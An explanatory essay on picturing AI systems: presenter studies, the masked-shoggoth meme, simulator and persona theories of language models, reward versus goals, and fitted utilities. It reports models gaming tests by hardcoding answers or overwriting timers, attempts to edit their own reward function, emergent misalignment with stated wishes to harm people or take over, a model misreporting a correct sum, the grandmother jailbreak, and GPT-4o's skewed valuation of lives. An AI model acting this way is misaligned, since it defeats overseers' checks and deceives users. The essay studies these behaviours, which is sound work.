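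### When realism makes a presenter more trustworthy

A study of science videos, *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, found no sign of the uncanny valley. Baake, Schmitt and Metag used an AI video generator to make four one-minute videos in which a computer-made presenter explained research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The script was the same in each, but the presenter was male or female, and either fairly realistic or more like a cartoon. The researchers analysed responses from 491 people in Germany, who each watched one video and rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

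Viewers rated the realistic presenters higher than the cartoonish ones on all three qualities, after the researchers allowed for factors such as age, trust in science and experience with AI. The researchers had expected the cartoonish presenters to do better, because earlier work had found that consistently stylised characters put people at ease.

The effects were small. Realism accounted for about 1 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in expertise ratings, 3 per cent for integrity and 4 per cent for benevolence. The cartoonish man got the highest expertise score, at 3.91 out of 5, and the cartoonish woman got the lowest, at 3.44. Because each combination had only one video, slightly smoother animation or a more attractive face could have produced some of these differences. Many participants also chose "don't know" when asked to judge a digital presenter's character.

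The study doesn't show that the uncanny valley has disappeared. Viewers rated the "highly realistic" presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism on average, so these may not have been lifelike enough to reach it. More importantly, the presenters were playing human science communicators, and the researchers didn't tell viewers beforehand that AI had produced them. The study is useful to a channel choosing a presenter, but it has little bearing on how to draw the AI system that the presenter is warning about, since a viewer can fear the robot because they trust the narrator.

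### A financial adviser called David

In a larger experiment, Reani and colleagues asked 1,256 people, mostly Americans, to chat with an AI financial adviser and then judge how risky it would be to follow its investment advice. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was named either David or a bot with a number, and wrote in either a friendly, human style or a procedural, machine-like one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the eight resulting versions.

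The adviser's writing style did the most to make it seem human, raising its score by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing. If this holds for cartoons, a robot's dialogue may do more than its face to make it seem like a person.

The link between human-likeness and perceived risk is more complicated than the paper's summary suggests. People who saw the adviser as more human also trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its advice. In this sense, human-likeness "lowered" perceived risk. But the eight randomly assigned designs did not produce reliable differences in trust. The link depends on how human each participant found the adviser, and someone who already trusted it might have rated it as more human for that reason. Reani and colleagues accept that their results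 don't prove that trust reduces perceived risk.

But among people who trusted the adviser equally, those who found it more human tended to see slightly more risk. Across the whole sample, this outweighed the reassuring effect. Feeling warmly towards the adviser didn't reliably make its advice seem safer either.

Participants who rated their own financial knowledge low were somewhat reassured by an adviser that seemed human, while those who rated it high were, if anything, more wary of it. Among those with low self-rated knowledge, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.093 points less perceived risk by way of trust in the adviser's competence. Among those with high self-rated knowledge, the reduction was 0.060. (The abstract reports this indirect effect as positive at high knowledge, but in the detailed results it is negative and only weaker.) The opposing link, between human-likeness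 and higher perceived risk, was indistinguishable from zero at low knowledge but reached 0.161 at high knowledge, which more than cancelled the reduction.

The experiment alone can't support the guess that newcomers to AI would find a friendly cartoon robot reassuring while engineers would find it suspicious. Its participants spoke to the adviser and considered a specific recommendation, whereas people watching a cartoon receive no advice. "Risk" meant the chance of a bad investment, not the chance that AI systems escape human control. The measured factors together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

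### The dogs and cats of Rational Animations

Explainer channels also use cute characters that don't stand for AI systems. Rational Animations has put cartoon dogs and cats in many of its videos, and a forum user called electroswing suggested removing them. When first visiting the channel, electroswing found the animals in a video about Bayes off-putting and wondered whether a 12-year-old had drawn them. The animals in *How to Take Over the Universe (in Three Easy Steps)* seemed fine to electroswing because they were subtle and the animation felt cohesive. The suggestion to remove the animals was part of a broader argument that the channel needed a consistent brand and a single likeable presenter or voice.

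Writer, the channel's creator, had defended its style in 2021 against a different complaint. A reader commented under the founding statement that some old videos made in Minecraft, a building game popular with children, looked confusing or unprofessional beside the animations. One of those videos showed a working artificial neuron built inside the game, which Writer had made at 17 and still considered brilliant. "YouTube channels shouldn't necessarily look professional, they just need to be good," Writer replied indignantly, but conceded that a "less quirky aesthetic" might be wise. The reader answered that the problem was inconsistency rather than quirkiness. Electroswing's more favourable view of the subtle animals also suggests that cute characters can work if they look as though they belong in the film.

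Electroswing also reported that, of the channel's eight videos from the previous year, the five with the most views had no dogs or cats in their thumbnails and the three with the fewest views did. If thumbnails made no difference and the order were random, those three would finish last only once in 56 tries. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but that doesn't make the animals a likely cause, because the videos presumably also differed in subject, title and age, any of which could affect views. Someone looking for a pattern in eight videos also has many features to choose from, which makes it easier to find one that matches by chance.

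A fair test would use the same video with different thumbnails. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* describes a tool that compares up to three versions and keeps the one that produces the most watch time. Rational Animations could use it to learn whether thumbnails with a cat attract fewer viewers. The channel would have to question viewers after the video to learn whether the cat makes them take a warning about AI less seriously.

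## What does the tentacled monster with a smiling mask claim about a language model?

The best-known picture of a large language model shows a shoggoth, a many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. It spread as a still image on social media, but it suits animation because it shows the model as the body and the assistant as a separate face, rather than using one figure for both.

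### From Antarctica to a training diagram

Lovecraft described shoggoths in *At the Mountains of Madness*, a novella he wrote in 1931. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of an alien civilisation that had bred shoggoths as servants. The creatures were shapeless masses of bubbles with eyes that formed and dissolved, and could change size and imitate organs to suit a task. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a set of slides for a course on post-training, Lambert recounts how they gradually developed minds of their own and rebelled.

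Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, traced how the creature was later used in discussions of AI. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned shoggoths together with AI terms and found 2,520. After cleaning the data, they had 1,271 posts with 630 images, dating from February 2014 to January 2024.

The connection between AI and shoggoths began in June 2015, when somebody leaked an image from a Google project soon to be released as DeepDream. The project used a neural network to turn ordinary photographs into strange composite animals. The image showed a slug-like mass of animal parts covered in eyes, and a Reddit user asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years, people mostly used the word for things AI systems drew.

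At the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, "shoggoth" became a word for a language model. A user on X had complained that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white drawing of two nearly identical monsters. The left one was labelled "GPT-3". The right one wore a smiling mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. TetraspaceWest borrowed the outline from a monster in the webcomic *Homestuck*, so the drawing shows a definite tentacled body. The original shoggoth is shapeless and grows whatever organ a task requires, which would have suited a general-purpose model better.

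In early February 2023, a user called anthrupad posted the version that teachers use, a more elaborate monster with arrows naming three stages of training. A month later Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, based a long thread about training on this image, and the thread drew nearly 700,000 views. By then Elon Musk had posted another version, which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme, a reference site for internet jokes.

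According to Goujon and Ricci, people shared the image both to show that they belonged to the circle that followed debates about AI and to explain training to outsiders. Outsiders may not take away that explanation, though. According to Know Your Meme, the image means that the "true powers" of chatbots are being masked for commercial release, a much stronger claim than any in anthrupad's labels.

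### Body, face and smile

In the labelled picture, the monster's huge body represents unsupervised learning (pre-training). A pinkish human face growing out of it represents supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a smaller set of annotated examples. A yellow smiley with the words "cherry on top" represents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The cherry comes from AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of learning to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is most of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

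The monster's body correctly represents pre-training as the first stage of training and the source of most of the model's knowledge. It also correctly shows that the result isn't a person and has no settled character. But the artist has drawn a single animal, and nothing in pre-training shows that the many characters a base model can produce belong to one creature with a will of its own. The eyes suggest that the creature keeps watching between messages, but a reader of the forum post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* pointed out that after a chatbot finishes its reply, nothing is running on the user's behalf until the next message arrives. The proportions of mask to body are also out of date, since developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025.

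The human face correctly shows that fine-tuning turns a general text predictor into something that holds a conversation, but it misleadingly suggests that the human qualities come from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. A more accurate drawing would show the body covered in human faces before fine-tuning, and one of them growing larger during it.

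The smiling mask correctly suggests that RLHF changes the manner of a model's answers and that clever prompts can get round it. But post-training adjusts the weights of the same network, so there is no unchanged face underneath, as a mask would imply. Most of what the network learned earlier does survive. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model.

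The other addition is that the monster itself does the deceiving. In the post that prompted the first drawing, humans had disguised GPT-3 because they couldn't bear the truth about it. In the drawing, as Lambert describes it, the monster holds up the mask on one of its tentacles. A still picture can leave it unclear who is fooling whom, but an animator who wants the mask to move has to decide who puts it on. Viewers see a company training a product if engineers fasten the mask to the monster, but they see a liar if the monster reaches for it when a user comes in.

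Lapses in the assistant's manner are often undramatic, though some enthusiasts treat every one as a glimpse of the monster. Researchers found that a chatbot asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times can drift into text that resembles its training data. When somebody sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use, it replied with many lines of computer code, apparently continuing a script containing that placeholder. Neither reply was hostile or addressed to anybody, and Marks and colleagues interpret both as cases where the model stops producing the Assistant and goes back to continuing documents.

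### Why draw something alien at all?

The best argument for alien images predates chatbots. Yudkowsky (2006), a founder of the LessWrong forum, made it in a draft of the chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because people are built very much alike, but it fails for anything built differently, and people don't notice when they are doing it.

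Yudkowsky's example comes from the covers of pulp science-fiction magazines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bug-Eyed Monsters* calls these grotesque, usually menacing aliens a visual cliché of the 1930s and 1940s. On some covers, the monster is carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to want her. Yudkowsky thinks the artist found the woman attractive, took this to be a fact about her rather than about himself, and never considered the insect's point of view. He doubts that the artist reasoned that all minds share human tastes.

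He then imagines the artist replying that the aliens might discover that human skin is pleasantly soft and use their advanced technology to make themselves prefer it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes. The artist's defense assumes that the aliens already share the human preference when they decide to change their tastes. Someone who argues that an intelligent machine would naturally come to value kindness, or revenge, may be making the same mistake.

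People seem to keep the habit even when they know better. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil that Yudkowsky describes, participants read stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They still tended to recall and explain the stories as if Uncomp had human limits. They did this even more strongly with God, though they said they believed God could be in several places at once. A narrator's warning that "this system does not think like a person" may therefore achieve very little if the figure on screen is a friendly robot. A monster might work better, but that is a guess, since the experiment varied stories and not pictures.

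Some behaviour of language models supports the shoggoth image. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Through reinforcement learning, networks that started from random weights have also learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so whatever drives their goal-directed play didn't come from imitating a person. Even Robert_AIZI, in the forum post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, thought the shoggoth an improvement on believing that the AI system simply is its friendly mask.

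The argument is weaker when applied to the shoggoth, for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky was writing about the range of all possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny part. A language model is not a random pick from that range, because it is trained to predict what humans write. Second, the shoggoth is itself a sort of bug-eyed monster. In another essay, *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky complains that fictional aliens are people in costume, and stresses that "the real problem is not shape, it is mind." Lovecraft's shoggoths, slaves who rebel, fit that complaint. One reader in the forum discussion insisted that the shoggoth was chosen because its motives are nothing like ours, but reported meeting someone who had taken it for a generic monster, as most viewers of an explainer animation probably will.

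### A simulator, a pile of masks or a bureaucracy

The shoggoth's popularity soon produced rival accounts of what, if anything, is behind the mask, although the most influential one had appeared before the drawing. In September 2022, a writer known as Janus published an essay called *Simulators* on LessWrong. As Lambert summarises the essay, a base model is a simulator of the text it was trained on, the characters it produces are "simulacra", and none of them is the model's identity. Janus argued that a base model is not an agent pursuing a goal, a genie carrying out orders or an oracle answering questions, which is how earlier writers on alignment had imagined advanced AI.

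The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander combined this idea with the drawing in January 2023. If trainers punish a simulator for producing bad characters, he wrote, it will produce good ones, until it plays only the helpful, honest and harmless Assistant. On this reading, the smiling mask is one more character, with no truer character behind it. Alexander also compared language models to humans, writing "We're both prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF," a line that Goujon and Ricci quote. In this comparison, parents and teachers shape a child's personality by rewarding acceptable behavior. If so, a mask produced by training is much less sinister than it looks in the picture.

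The word "shoggoth" suggests motives even when a writer tries to avoid them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Colin Fraser uses it as a name for the language model, which writes Claude's half of a transcript while the user writes the other half. Fraser wonders whether the model has motivations at all, but in the next sentence he writes that it "wants" to generate text that will please the people who rate it.

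In March 2023, Robert_AIZI objected that people had fallen for a shell game, the street swindle in which a victim bets on which of three shells hides a ball that the swindler has already palmed. The shells are the characters, and the ball is the model's real identity. A model could play a shoggoth if asked, but that wouldn't make the shoggoth any more real than the assistant. There might be only more masks under the masks. Superhuman ability wouldn't prove that a hidden genius was at work either, since the model might have a mask of one particular genius, use a different expert for each task, or in effect average many experts' answers.

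The best-known reply, which Lambert credits to the essayist Gwern, was that masks don't think. If there are only masks, it is unclear where the acting happens, so it makes more sense to suppose that there is an actor. Gwern's actor only tries to infer who is writing the present text and imitate that person. Gwern used this to explain why people can sometimes get forbidden information by asking a chatbot to play their grandmother telling a bedtime story. Hardly any training text features an AI assistant pretending to be a grandmother, so the grandmother mask tends to replace the assistant mask when it should go on top of it.

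Something must do the computing, but that doesn't mean it has plans. A further argument, made under the post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, tries to show that it could. It holds that whatever selects and runs the characters must be at least as capable as the cleverest of them. If a future model can simulate a brilliant schemer, the argument goes, the process behind the schemer must be brilliant too, and its rules of thumb could develop into goals of its own. It could then use any character as a puppet. Robert_AIZI answered that the laws of physics produce clever humans without being clever or wanting anything. The other side replied that physics is wasteful because it works out every particle, whereas a language model has limited resources and must choose what to model in detail, which requires something more like judgement.

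The two sides actually disagree on this point, and no one in the exchange had decisive evidence. The reply about resources is a good reason to expect sophisticated machinery behind the characters, but a weaker reason to expect that machinery to have preferences about the world, because choosing which details of a story to work out is a different skill from choosing what should happen to humanity.

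Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing in *The Economist* in June 2023, compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, which are also vast, impersonal systems that condense what many people know into something simpler, such as a price or a category on a form. People have lived among such monsters for a long time. These systems are as large and strange as the shoggoth, but the comparison doesn't require a secret self, since a market has no wishes and can still ruin someone. It also draws attention to the people who run and profit from the system, whom the picture of a lone beast leaves out. But markets and bureaucracies are made up of people with intentions, and a language model isn't, so the comparison can't settle whether a model could acquire goals of its own.

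### Predicting the assistant as a character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most systematic attempt to turn the simulator view into a predictive theory. On this view, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can produce. Training on an answer should therefore make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would have given it.

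This helps to explain an odd set of results known as emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. These behaviors have little in common, except that a person who slips security flaws into someone else's program may well be malicious. When the user instead asked for insecure code, so that writing it was merely helpful, training on the same code didn't produce the wider hostility. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

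Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the explanation came after the result. Careless but decent programmers write a lot of insecure code, so the theory could also have explained the model becoming a sloppier assistant. The bird names are stronger evidence, since few modern characters would use them. Supporters of the theory could test it more fairly by writing down, before a new experiment, which character they expect to emerge.

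Evidence from inside the models depends less on hindsight. Researchers who examined a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. So the training seems to have strengthened a type of villain that the model already represented, rather than bringing out a new and alien motive.

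Fiction about AI also influences models. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example of a disastrous AI goal. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model probably gave the goal that an AI in a story would have. They also cite Tice and others, who found that adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding benign ones made it behave better. The script of a video about a monstrous AI could conceivably end up in pre-training text.

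If the theory is broadly right, human terms are useful for the Assistant's training as well as its character, because training is a kind of upbringing. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but praise for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting instead. Marks and colleagues apply this to confidential instructions, which a developer could train the Assistant to protect either by claiming not to know them or by saying it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, and they predict that rewarding it would produce a character more willing to lie elsewhere.

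They limit this to the character's intentions. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that it was, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and called it correct. They attribute this to the model trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and doing it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove, since almost any inhuman behaviour could count as bad acting.

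### From a shoggoth to an operating system

Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on what, besides the Assistant's character, might explain an AI assistant's behavior. The masked shoggoth is at one end of that range.

| View | What is behind the Assistant | How behaviour could depart from the Assistant's character |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | An agent with alien goals | It overrides the Assistant when that suits its goals |
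| Router | A simple mechanism that picks a character | It switches characters, but some character is always speaking |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, playing the Assistant | It distorts the part for its own purposes |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | The plot corrupts the Assistant, though the Assistant never planned it |
| Operating system | A simulation engine with no goals | Only through faults or simple filters |

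The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful to a scriptwriter. If a company trains its assistant to keep users talking, the model might learn to notice when a user is losing interest and switch to a livelier character. None of the characters would want to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to. An artist could show this as a carousel of masks turned by a small, dull mechanism. The picture is much less frightening than a shoggoth and still shows how a system could work against its users.

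By the end of pre-training, a model can already simulate characters who pursue goals. Adapting one of them is an easier way to satisfy the trainers than building a new agent from nothing, which is the main reason to expect the Assistant to account for most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this with the way evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. The reason would be weaker if developers did far more post-training, or trained models on jobs for which no human character is much of a guide, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

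### Looking for a goal that no character has

The most direct way to look for a shoggoth is to remove the Assistant by prompting a post-trained model outside the chat format. The model then mostly continues documents as a base model would, as with the cat poem that turned into a programming notebook. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because an alien agent with steady goals should show itself more often, unless it were hiding.

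They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a user's message that promised it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability question about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the outcome, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference held across 50 versions of the test with different tasks and with the sides swapped. The base model from which Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave each side about an even chance.

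So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines, and the model was no longer purely a neutral predictor of text. Supporters of the shoggoth view can read this as evidence that the model itself has preferences. Supporters of the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The overlap between role-play characters and the Assistant in *Many Are My Names* gives some independent support for leakage.

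The coin test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model favoured exactly what the Assistant would favour. Better evidence for a shoggoth would be a preference that the Assistant doesn't share. In the forum debate, Robert_AIZI had asked for similar evidence, a goal that a model pursues whichever character it is playing. A human actor, for example, might make both Hamlet and Macbeth call for higher pay for actors. Researchers could have a model play a miser, a nurse and a weather forecaster, and check whether all three steer events in a direction that neither their roles nor the Assistant's preferences explain. They would also need to test the base model, to rule out a tendency it had learned from the text it was trained on. A clear positive result would be hard to reconcile with the operating system view. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, since a capable agent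 might wait for a better opportunity.

Distinguishing a router, which switches between characters, from a dishonest character would require looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. The user would get the same answer either way. A detector trained to recognise the internal signs of a character lying should catch Alice's lie but miss the switch to Bob. If so, safety teams would need another way to detect the switch.

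The answer may also change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues write that their theory didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and give no measurement.

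## What does a score counter or goal meter say about what an AI wants?

An animator can use a score counter to show a goal without drawing a creature that has it. If a number on the screen goes up whenever an AI system acts, viewers will probably conclude that the system wants to raise it, much as they conclude that a blob wants whatever it keeps moving towards. They may be right, but the number can stand for four different things, and a system can be very good at raising some of them without having seen or wanted them.

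CoinRun has all four. In this platform game, an agent learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

| Number | What it is | In CoinRun | Who or what has access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that a training process uses to make some behaviours more likely and others less likely | Points for reaching the coin | The training program; the agent need not receive it |
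| Outside measure | A score by which people judge the system | How often the agent gets the coin after the researchers move it | The researchers, and anyone they tell |
| Utility function | A mathematical summary of preferences that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers | A higher number for reaching the right-hand end | Whoever works it out from the agent's choices; the agent may contain no such formula |
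| Learned goal | What the system has come to steer towards | Apparently the right-hand end | Nobody directly; researchers infer it by changing the situation |

During training, one counter could stand for all four, because the agent gets the coin whenever it reaches the end. Once the coin moves, the count of coins falls behind while the count of finished levels keeps rising, so the animator has to choose which to show. The counter's position also matters, because a counter inside a robot's head looks like the robot's desire, while one on a trainer's desk looks like the trainer's way of keeping score.

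### How reward works on a system that can't see it

People often say that a system in reinforcement learning "tries to get reward", which makes reward sound like a treat. In a common family of training methods called policy gradients, it is more like a volume knob. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. After the system has acted, the training program adjusts the system's parameters (the weights, in a neural network) by a simple rule:

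change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward, and α is a small number that scales each step. A large positive reward therefore produces a large step towards repeating the action, a reward of zero produces no step, and a negative reward produces a step away from it.

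Suppose an agent has a single parameter, θ, and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise left. At θ = 0, the chance of going right is 50 per cent. If the agent goes right and the training program records a reward of 10, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, where 0.1 is the learning rate α and 0.5 is the gradient term. The chance of going right next time rises to about 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised it to only 52.5 per cent.

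The 10 appears in the training program's sum and nowhere in the agent. The agent didn't need to see the 10, know that it existed or prefer it to a 2. After training ends, the developers can delete the reward program, and the agent will still go right as often as before. So a counter that keeps ticking above a robot after its release would be a strange picture of reward, unless the developers were still training the robot.

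Some systems do see a score. A game may show the points on the screen that the agent receives as input, and a user may tell a chatbot exactly how its work will be marked. But the rule for changing the parameters works even if the system never sees the score, and we can't predict from that rule how a system that does see the score will respond to it.

### Is reward what the system wants?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner drew a strong conclusion from this in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the trash going in, such as recognising a wrapper and picking it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner saw no reason for it to start pressing the button itself, because none of the processing strengthened so far had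 been about the button. It would even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

Turner argued that training favours everything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours wanting reward. This was a reply to the objection that training should produce systems that want reward, because it favours whichever systems get the most. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people mostly want other things. The CoinRun agent fits Turner's argument well, since running right went along with reward throughout its training.

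Turner argued that ordinary training was unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", a term he reserved for an AI system that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can have only one. He did not claim that an AI system could never want reward.

Critics thought Turner had generalised from too narrow a class of methods. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay was about methods that adjust behaviour without consulting a model of the world. A program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, searches ahead for the moves with the best predicted result, so a predicted score does guide its choices. Another reply was that even a simple training method could produce a network that had learned to plan for reward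 internally. The update rule describes how training changes a system, and the resulting system may be more complex than the rule.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says he used to think a system would form its main goals before it knew what reward was, as children love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model's pre-training data includes text about reward, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

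### Models that cheat on their tests

By 2025 there was plenty of evidence that language models game their scores. A model asked to write a function that passes a set of tests may just write the expected answers into the code. One reader of Turner's follow-up recalled a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. Turner said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other released model he had used.

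People usually call this reward hacking, but Turner thinks the name covers two different behaviours. One is specification gaming, as when the racing boat drove in circles for points or a model writes in the answers. The other is reward optimization, in which a system pursues the reward number for its own sake and would overwrite the reward program if it could. He considers nearly all the cases seen so far to be specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards altering its own reward function, he counts only 8 attempts to do so in 33,000 trials.

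A counter labelled "tests passed" would suit the models that wrote in the answers, because they did raise an outside measure. Presenting that counter as what the models want would be a stronger claim. A reader who replied to Turner made a limited version of that claim about OpenAI's o3, saying that it does seem to want to "solve the task" and will do odd things that training never explicitly rewarded if they fit its idea of a solution. The reader doubted that this extended beyond certain kinds of coding, or that o3 would tamper with the reward itself.

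Another reader couldn't see why the distinction mattered, since both kinds of system would behave alike except in the rare case where one could reach the memory that holds the reward. A third answered that the distinction would change what developers should worry about. If a system cared about reward, developers could stop wondering which other goal it had picked up and focus on making the reward program hard to break into. The third reader has the better argument, because developers who misunderstand a system's goal will guard the wrong thing.

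Models also sometimes write sentences such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" while they reason. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner points out that researchers can't reliably tell these explanations apart by reading the reasoning.

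He suggests he would change his mind if a system trained in the standard way, given a clear choice, preferred extra reward with the task undone to a finished task with no extra reward. It would have to do so more than 70 per cent of the time across many kinds of task, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. An animator could stage a version of this test by giving the trash robot two levers. One raises the counter but leaves the trash on the floor, and the other clears the floor but doesn't change the counter. Watching which lever the robot repeatedly pulls will tell viewers much more about its goal than a counter that rises whenever the floor gets cleaner.

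### What a full meter means

A utility function uses numbers to summarise a system's preferences and doesn't change them. Suppose a system can choose between a sure outcome worth 10 and a gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 30 or 0. The gamble's expected utility is the average of its possible results weighted by their chances, which is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. Since 15 is more than 10, a system that maximises expected utility takes the gamble.

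Now replace every utility u with 2u + 5. The numbers all change, but the choice doesn't. Taking square roots is different.

| | u | 2u + 5 | √u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure outcome | 10 | 25 | 3.16 |
| Good result of the gamble | 30 | 65 | 5.48 |
| Bad result of the gamble | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 15 | 35 | 2.74 |
| What the system chooses | Gamble | Gamble | Sure outcome |

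All three columns rank the outcomes in the same order. In the first two, the good result is also three times as far above the bad one as the sure outcome is. The third column uses square roots, which shrink the upper gap and make the system cautious. A utility scale's ranking is therefore meaningful, and so are the relative sizes of its gaps when chance is involved. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

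A meter can mislead viewers because they look at how full it is. A robot whose meter shows 80 doesn't want anything twice as much as a robot whose meter shows 40, and a low reading doesn't mean that a robot is suffering from a lack. A full meter means only that no outcome ranks higher. A system that is 99 per cent sure of having reached the best outcome could still do better by raising that to 99.9 per cent, even though a full meter makes it look content and able to stop.

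### Do language models have utilities to display?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are orderly enough for a utility function to describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Their examples range from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the descriptions in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each one.

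They then gave every outcome a bell curve of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ², and adjusted the curves to fit the answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard function that converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent. If x's average is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, it is about 84 per cent. So even the fitted utilities are ranges, and a needle resting on one value would leave out half of what the researchers estimated.

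The larger models had very consistent preferences. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also tended to value a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. The researchers could predict much of the ranking from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the ranking isn't only a pattern in the answers. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

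Some of the preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly.

I would be careful about putting that "10" on a screen. It comes from fitting a curve of the form U = a ln(N) + b to the utilities of different numbers of lives N, and because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio. If two countries' curves share the same a, a gap of only 2.3a between them gives a tenfold exchange rate. The bias may well be real, but the researchers calculated the exact rate from many answers, and a meter would make it look like a number stored inside the model.

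Later work has mostly questioned whether these preferences affect what models do. *Utility Engineering* relied on what models say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead studies their choices between real tasks, and cites another 2026 study that found models' revealed preferences to be only moderately coherent. It also cites work in which different models reported almost identical values but often behaved in ways quite different from those values.

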